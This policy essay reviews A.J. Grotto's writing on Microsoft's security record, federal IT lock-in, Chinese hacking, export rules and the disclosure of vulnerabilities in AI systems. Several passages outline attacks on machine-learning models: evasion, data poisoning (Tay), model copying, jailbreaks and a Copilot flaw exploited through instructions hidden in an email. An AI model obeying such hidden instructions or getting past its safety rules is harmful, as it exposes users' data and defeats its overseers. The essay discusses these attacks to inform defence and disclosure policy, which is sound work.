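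A later attack supports his argument. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department spotted them because it had paid for better logs, which Microsoft then agreed to give more customers at no extra charge. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security, and could reasonably cite that as evidence that public pressure works even without more competition.

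In *How can DOGE fix federal IT?*, a Federal News Network commentary, Grotto (2025) extended the complaint to all federal technology. DOGE was the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the second Trump administration. Grotto cited estimates that the government pays two to four times as much as the private sector for its technology, and complained that vendors charge extra for security features that protect against flaws in their own products. He counted his own work on the 2016 plan and the 2017 executive order among several efforts that had made only incremental progress. He proposed that Musk target vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that is too costly to replace.

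Lock-in usually builds gradually. An agency buys email and office software from one company, then uses that company's login system to control access to its other programs. Staff learn the tools, and technicians write small programs that work only with them. The supplier then offers its security products as part of a package, perhaps free for the first year. By then, rivals have to persuade the agency to pay twice for the same function if they sell better security software, or to rebuild its login system if they sell better email.

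ProPublica investigated a real case that began after the SolarWinds hack, when President Joe Biden asked the heads of the big technology companies to help strengthen the country's defences. Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them. Once the free period ended, agencies had to pay for the upgrades or go through a difficult switch to another supplier, and many paid. Microsoft said it had responded to an urgent government request to protect agencies under attack. Both accounts can be true, since an offer can improve security now and reduce competition later. In September 2025 the government accepted a similar arrangement for AI, which let agencies with Microsoft's top office package use its Copilot assistant free for up to a year.

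The best reply to Grotto's 2025 commentary is that the government caused much of the problem itself. Nextgov's *Uncle Sam's software sprawl* (2025) accepts that agencies have been locked into deals with a few software giants, but blames a disjointed procurement system as well as aggressive vendors. It argues that most agencies don't know what software they own or need, and such agencies will overpay even in a competitive market. Its author had written a paper for NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Microsoft's competitors Google and Amazon, so the article's criticism of the government is not meant as a favour to Microsoft. The comparison between government and private-sector prices also needs care, because the government spends most of its technology budget on keeping old systems running, some of which have no private equivalent. DOGE did not last long enough to test the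 idea; in November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office confirmed that it no longer existed as a central body.

### AI and the number of flaws

In June 2026 Grotto connected his criticism of Microsoft with AI in a CPO Magazine article, "Who Will Break Who: Microsoft or Mythos?" Mythos is an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Grotto asked what such a model means for systems that have routinely proved insecure, using Microsoft as his example.

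The number of known flaws has been rising. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026), Microsoft fixed 173 vulnerabilities in its April release and more than 137 in May, bringing its five-month total to over 500. The company acknowledged that AI tools were driving the increase and expected releases to keep growing. Its own AI system, codenamed MDASH, found 16 of the May flaws, including four critical ones, before any human researcher did.

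These figures don't show that Microsoft's software is getting worse, because a flaw the company finds and fixes this year may have been there for a decade. Microsoft told CRN, in *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*, that it uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities more quickly to protect customers. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws in the April release. Severity may be a better guide than the total. Sivesind (2026), in *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report*, describes an annual count by the security company BeyondTrust in which the total fell by 6 per cent to 1,273 while the number of critical vulnerabilities doubled, though better searching could also explain that increase.

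Customers' ability to keep up with fixes is important to Grotto's argument. Each fix protects an agency only after its staff have tested and installed it, so a supplier that finds flaws faster also gives them more work. An agency with one dominant supplier gets much of that work at once. Splitting its purchases would reduce the damage from any single flaw, but staff would have to follow several suppliers' updates. Grotto's case for competition is therefore stronger on improving suppliers' software than on easing an agency's daily work.

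### His outside interests

CPO Magazine's biography of Grotto discloses that he advises Google Cloud. Google sells alternatives to Microsoft's email, office and cloud products, so it would gain if agencies followed his advice. Fortinet's *AJ Grotto* also lists him as head of Sagewood Global Strategies, a consultancy on technology policy and risk, and as an adviser to the cybersecurity company Cygnvs.

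Microsoft has used this kind of connection against another critic. When Roger Cressey, also a former White House cyber official, attacked its security record, the company declined to comment but pointed out that Google Cloud was his client, Lyons reported in The Register. Readers should know about such ties, which are a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't have them. Such evidence exists on logging and the 2023 hack, but Grotto's claims about the cost of lock-in have less independent support.

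He has also sat on the board of Slamfire, which owns the game studio Turtle Rock and is a subsidiary of China's Tencent. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a designation Tencent disputes. If anything, the board role would give him a reason to be lenient toward China, but his recent writing on Chinese hacking is not.

### The hack of Congress

In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had got into email systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services. Nusca (2026), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hackers accessed email of U.S. congressional committee staff*, presents the breach as reported but not established. The Chinese embassy condemned the accusation, according to SaharaReporters' *Chinese Hacking Group ‘Salt Typhoon’ Hacks Emails Of U.S. House Committee Staff* (2026), and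 the committees did not immediately comment.

Grotto responded in March with *When Congress gets hacked*, another commentary for Federal News Network. He argued that Congress is a victim but must also ensure that cyber laws and budgets are adequate and be open about its own security problems. He called for stronger congressional leadership, particularly against Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

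Leiserson (2025) had already criticised Congress over the telecoms hack, calling it a missed opportunity for oversight in *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon*. Congressional oversight was needed more by then, because the Trump administration had dismissed the members of the federal review board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. But Congress is an awkward choice to provide it, because many committees have a claim to jurisdiction over cybersecurity and the same Congress has twice let the information-sharing law lapse. Hearings can force companies and officials to explain themselves, as Smith's did, but the old routers would still need to be replaced.

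### Export rules and AI competition

Grotto has written little specifically about US-Chinese competition over AI. He advised the commerce secretary on national security reviews of foreign investment in technology, and he now teaches economic statecraft. Stanford University lists him at its Taiwan science and technology hub. His 2019 proposal concerned digital technology in general, and applying it to the current export rules is an inference.

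American controls on AI chips somewhat support the case for an alliance, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the machinery that advanced chip factories need. But the newest American rule could strain such an alliance. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers data centres in other countries, so Europeans who worry about American control of their technology can cite it as another example.

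China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so a country that runs a freely downloadable Chinese model could keep using it. A government that depends on Chinese AI might still take the proposal as a warning and look for a Western supplier.

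## Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Grotto's most detailed proposal on AI is about what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Jim Dempsey and Grotto argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (November 2021) that cybersecurity already had most of the procedures AI needed. Dempsey is a lawyer who taught at Berkeley and advised Grotto's Stanford program. NIST paid for some of the research.

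The paper covers two connected practices. In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it to those who can fix it, and later to the public. Vulnerability management is an organisation's routine for finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities in the systems it uses. The paper's main claim is that both practices already apply to AI, because an AI model is software, and that agencies and companies should say so in their policies.

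### The 2021 proposal

The paper's abstract names four kinds of attack. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. One team fooled three image-recognition models on between 64 and 72 per cent of the images tested by changing a single pixel in each. Data poisoning corrupts the material a model learns from. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, got it to post racist messages within hours of its launch. In model replication, someone with ordinary access asks a model enough questions to build a copy, which they can then use to practise attacks. The fourth kind exploits ordinary software flaws in the code and computers around the model. The paper also describes two threats to privacy, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data or works out whether a particular record was in it.

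Dempsey and Grotto thought disclosure would help mainly because so few organisations knew they had a problem. They cite a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. Most such systems can't detect an attack, so an outsider's report may be the first warning. A published disclosure policy also sets out what researchers may test and how long they should wait before publishing, and it can protect those who follow the rules from prosecution under hacking laws. But they warned that some organisations invite reports without the staff to deal with them.

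If AI is just software, a policy on software vulnerabilities shouldn't need to mention it, but Dempsey (2021) pointed out in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that many people would then not realise the policy covered AI. He and Grotto wanted policies to name AI for the time being, while insisting that policies that didn't name it still applied to it.

Most of their recommendations ask an agency to extend work it was already doing:

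- The Department of Homeland Security should state that its 2020 directive, which made civilian agencies publish disclosure policies, covers AI, and should study what is different about AI vulnerabilities.
- NIST should mention AI in its guidance on software suppliers and on vulnerability disclosure. Its planned AI risk framework should presume that AI risks extend other digital risks unless someone proves otherwise, and its draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning should include ordinary attacks on the surrounding system.
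- The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and others should make sure that a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, names any pre-trained models inside.
- The White House budget office should carry out a December 2020 order that required agencies to review the AI they used and to fix or retire unsafe systems. It should combine this with Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity.

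The authors also suggested, more tentatively, that the government fund research or convene a group on handling AI vulnerabilities in bulk without CVE numbers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. Security teams and their scanning tools rely on it so heavily that they may never deal with a flaw without a number.

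### An altered road sign

Suppose a car's camera reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit on the dashboard. A university researcher finds on a test track that a few stickers on a sign make the dashboard show the wrong limit. She looks up the carmaker's disclosure policy and sends in her photographs.

The security team reproduces the error and looks for the cause. The model learned to recognise signs from thousands of photographs, so no single line of code is wrong. A programmer could correct a few lines if the fault were in the code that decodes the camera's images. The team also has to decide how serious the problem is. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, tried scoring this general weakness on the standard ten-point severity scale and got 10.0, because the scale is based on a reasonable worst case and the same weakness could crash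 a self-driving car. That score is plainly too high for a dashboard display.

The next step is coordination, which means telling everyone else who needs to act. The carmaker bought the model from a supplier, who had adapted a free pre-trained model. Other companies also use that pre-trained model in their products, and nobody has a list of those products. The same stickers may fool some of them and not others, since each company has trained its copy slightly differently.

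A researcher normally delays public disclosure so that the company can prepare a patch, but here the company may have no patch however long she waits. The supplier can retrain the model on altered signs, but different stickers may still cause misreadings, and the model may get worse at reading normal signs. The carmaker's best response may be to check the camera's reading against the speed limit on a digital map and show no limit when the two disagree. This reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. If the camera controlled the brakes, the carmaker might have to switch the feature off.

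Dempsey and Grotto saw most of these difficulties. They expected organisations to rely more on limiting harm than on repair, and sometimes to withdraw a model or never deploy it. They were reluctant to rule out machine learning for all uses where safety is at stake, but wanted every risk assessment to start from the assumption that the model is vulnerable.

### Objections and amendments

The CVE catalogue was the hardest part of the existing system to extend. A year before the Stanford paper, Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre had asked what would happen if gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, got its own CVE entry for producing models that attackers can fool. The catalogue's rules seemed to allow it, and MD5, a weak cryptographic algorithm, already had an entry. But nobody is responsible for gradient descent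 in the way a standards body is for MD5. The entry would also stay open indefinitely, a problem for the many organisations whose rules require them to promptly fix anything with a CVE number.

The researchers then considered giving numbers to individual trained models. A model usually has an owner and a version, so the advice could be more specific, but academics might stop sharing their models if they thought an entry would harm their reputation. The researchers made no clear recommendation. Dempsey and Grotto were also unsure whether the catalogue could be adapted, and argued that disclosure policies did not need to wait for an answer.

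Practice has since settled part of this. In 2025 Microsoft issued a CVE entry for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a user's data through instructions hidden in an email. A CVE entry suited this flaw because Microsoft owns Copilot and could change it. The underlying weakness is that language models can't reliably tell instructions from other text, and it still has no owner or complete fix.

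Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, put more weight on the lack of patches. They describe a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent and needed extra training on over a billion images, yet altered images still fooled the system more than half the time. They concluded that disclosure should inform users as well as vendors, since users would have to decide how much risk to accept. The supplier in the example should therefore tell the carmaker about a vulnerability even if it can't offer a repair.

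They also wanted researchers to publish more working demonstrations of attacks, which they considered fairly safe because attacks on machine learning rarely worked well outside the laboratory. That advice was reasonable in 2022 for attacks that used stickers and noise patterns, but it is weaker for AI assistants that can read a company's email.

Dempsey helped refine the 2021 position. In July 2022 Grotto's program and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop, and Dempsey, Spring and Lohn were among those who wrote up the results. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) still thought existing methods could handle AI vulnerabilities, but with extensions or adjustments that organisations would have to discover by experiment. They stressed that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.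 For example, sunglasses make facial recognition harder, but wearing them is hardly an attack. The group saw no need to rewrite anti-hacking laws for AI. It wanted governments to provide places to test models or to enable security audits, as well as writing standards.

A year later, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending disclosure beyond security to any "flaw", defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. If a hiring model marked down applicants from one region, that would count as a flaw even if nobody had attacked the model. A single mistake usually would not. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, for example, but a simple way to get any message past it would count. Developers would publish each model's purpose and limits, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether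 a report was valid. Because a developer could define a model's purpose narrowly to avoid complaints, the scope would be widened when people commonly use the model for something else.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) reject the Stanford approach more directly, calling attempts to adapt existing reporting methods "doomed to fail". An outsider often can't verify a report without seeing the model or its training data, which the owner wants to keep secret. One attack can also work on many unrelated models, so no company takes responsibility. They want an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. Their objections are strong against a public catalogue that tries to describe every AI weakness, but less persuasive against a company's own disclosure policy, because the company can test its own model without showing it to anyone.

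### What companies actually do

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, provide the best evidence on companies. They took 264 vendors from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for their disclosure policies on company websites, in a directory of security contacts and on platforms that pay people for reporting flaws. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no channel for reporting any vulnerability and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among companies that supply AI models, just 8 per cent had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

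If a policy covers AI unless it says otherwise, the 18 per cent figure understates how many companies would have to consider a report. But the figure supports the worry about wording, because a researcher can't tell from a policy that doesn't mention AI whether the company will take her report seriously or send her a lawyer's letter. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18 per cent of the rest.

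Companies whose policies listed specific problems were most likely to accept reports of those that resemble a conventional break-in or threaten the company's own property. All nine companies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model copying. Four out of five accepted reports of altered inputs, the category that includes the road sign. But eight out of 11 excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and six out of seven excluded false statements by a chatbot. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because preventing them completely might be infeasible. These numbers are small, but they suggest that companies often reject reports of problems they don't know how to fix, which are the ones Lohn and Hoffman thought users most needed to hear about.

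For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in open-source software. In their preliminary results, 49.5 per cent of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, against 0.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities in other software.

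The most common AI flaws were ordinary programming errors, such as letting a user open files that should be off limits. Programmers know how to fix these, so the gap does not prove that AI flaws cannot be patched. The researchers attribute it to the complexity of the patches. The AI reports were also newer, so some of the gap may reflect the shorter time projects had to respond. Either way, the result supports the Stanford authors' point that a reporting channel is of little use without people to act on the reports.

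The same study found that 44.4 per cent of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE numbers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's expanded version of the catalogue. Many more problems never get a number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on the code-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of these discussions had a CVE number. That percentage exaggerates the gap, because several discussions can concern the same flaw and others may concern no real flaw.

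### What governments have adopted

American officials have since followed much of the paper's advice, though there is no evidence that the paper influenced them. The closest match is an executive order that Trump signed in June 2025. It required the defence and homeland security departments and the director of national intelligence to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability management by November. In July, the AI Action Plan proposed the AI information-sharing centre and called on agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels.

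NIST published its catalogue of attacks on machine learning in 2024. That year it also added an AI supplement to its guidance on secure software, which asks developers to include AI models in their disclosure policies. Its 2023 AI risk framework advises organisations to treat AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy, but it is still a separate framework. A draft guide from December 2025 on applying the main cybersecurity framework to AI comes closer to what the authors wanted.

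The budget office told agencies in 2024 to stop using AI that affected people's safety or rights unless it met minimum safeguards, and the Trump administration kept a similar rule for "high-impact" AI. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, recommended in 2023 that bills of materials include AI models, but did not require it. CISA doesn't seem to have amended the 2020 directive to name AI.

In Europe, AI companies fall mostly under general rules. Cattell and colleagues note that EU law requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up disclosure processes, and that the Cyber Resilience Act will require the same of software manufacturers. This fits the view that AI is software, although a manufacturer could still dispute whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

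### When AI finds the flaw

The 2021 paper is about people finding flaws in AI. By 2026 AI was also finding flaws in other technology, including the Microsoft products Grotto had criticised. In July Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic described both attacks publicly, which was fairly safe because neither affected a system in use.

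In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories also noted that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The companies were much more secretive about the next discovery. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography used to secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They saw no immediate threat to the public and supported a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. They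 plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The newsletter also says the government gave mixed signals on 2 December. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

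Dempsey and Grotto's recommendations don't cover this case, because the weaknesses are in cryptography, not in an AI model. Ordinary coordinated disclosure, which they wanted to extend to AI, partly fits. It fits this case better than the road sign, because a replacement exists and secrecy gives people time to install it. The weaknesses could also be given a CVE entry, as MD5's were.

Coordinated disclosure means telling whoever can fix the problem, which in this case includes almost everyone who runs an affected system. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to replace first, and can only follow the general advice to move to the new standards. Outside cryptographers also can't check the findings.

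The government's part in the decision is also a problem because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret that a software company wouldn't have. Nothing suggests that the agency is exploiting these weaknesses. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether its intelligence agencies should disclose the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for spying, but Dempsey and Grotto mention it only briefly and treat it as distinct from vulnerability disclosure. Their paper offers companies no guidance on how much say to give an agency like the NSA.

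Withholding the methods is defensible for now, because replacing cryptography across the internet will take years and a published attack could help criminals long before then. But an ordinary disclosure policy sets how long researchers wait before publishing, and the companies have not set a date. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a lab elsewhere finds the same weaknesses, secrecy will no longer protect systems that have not been upgraded.
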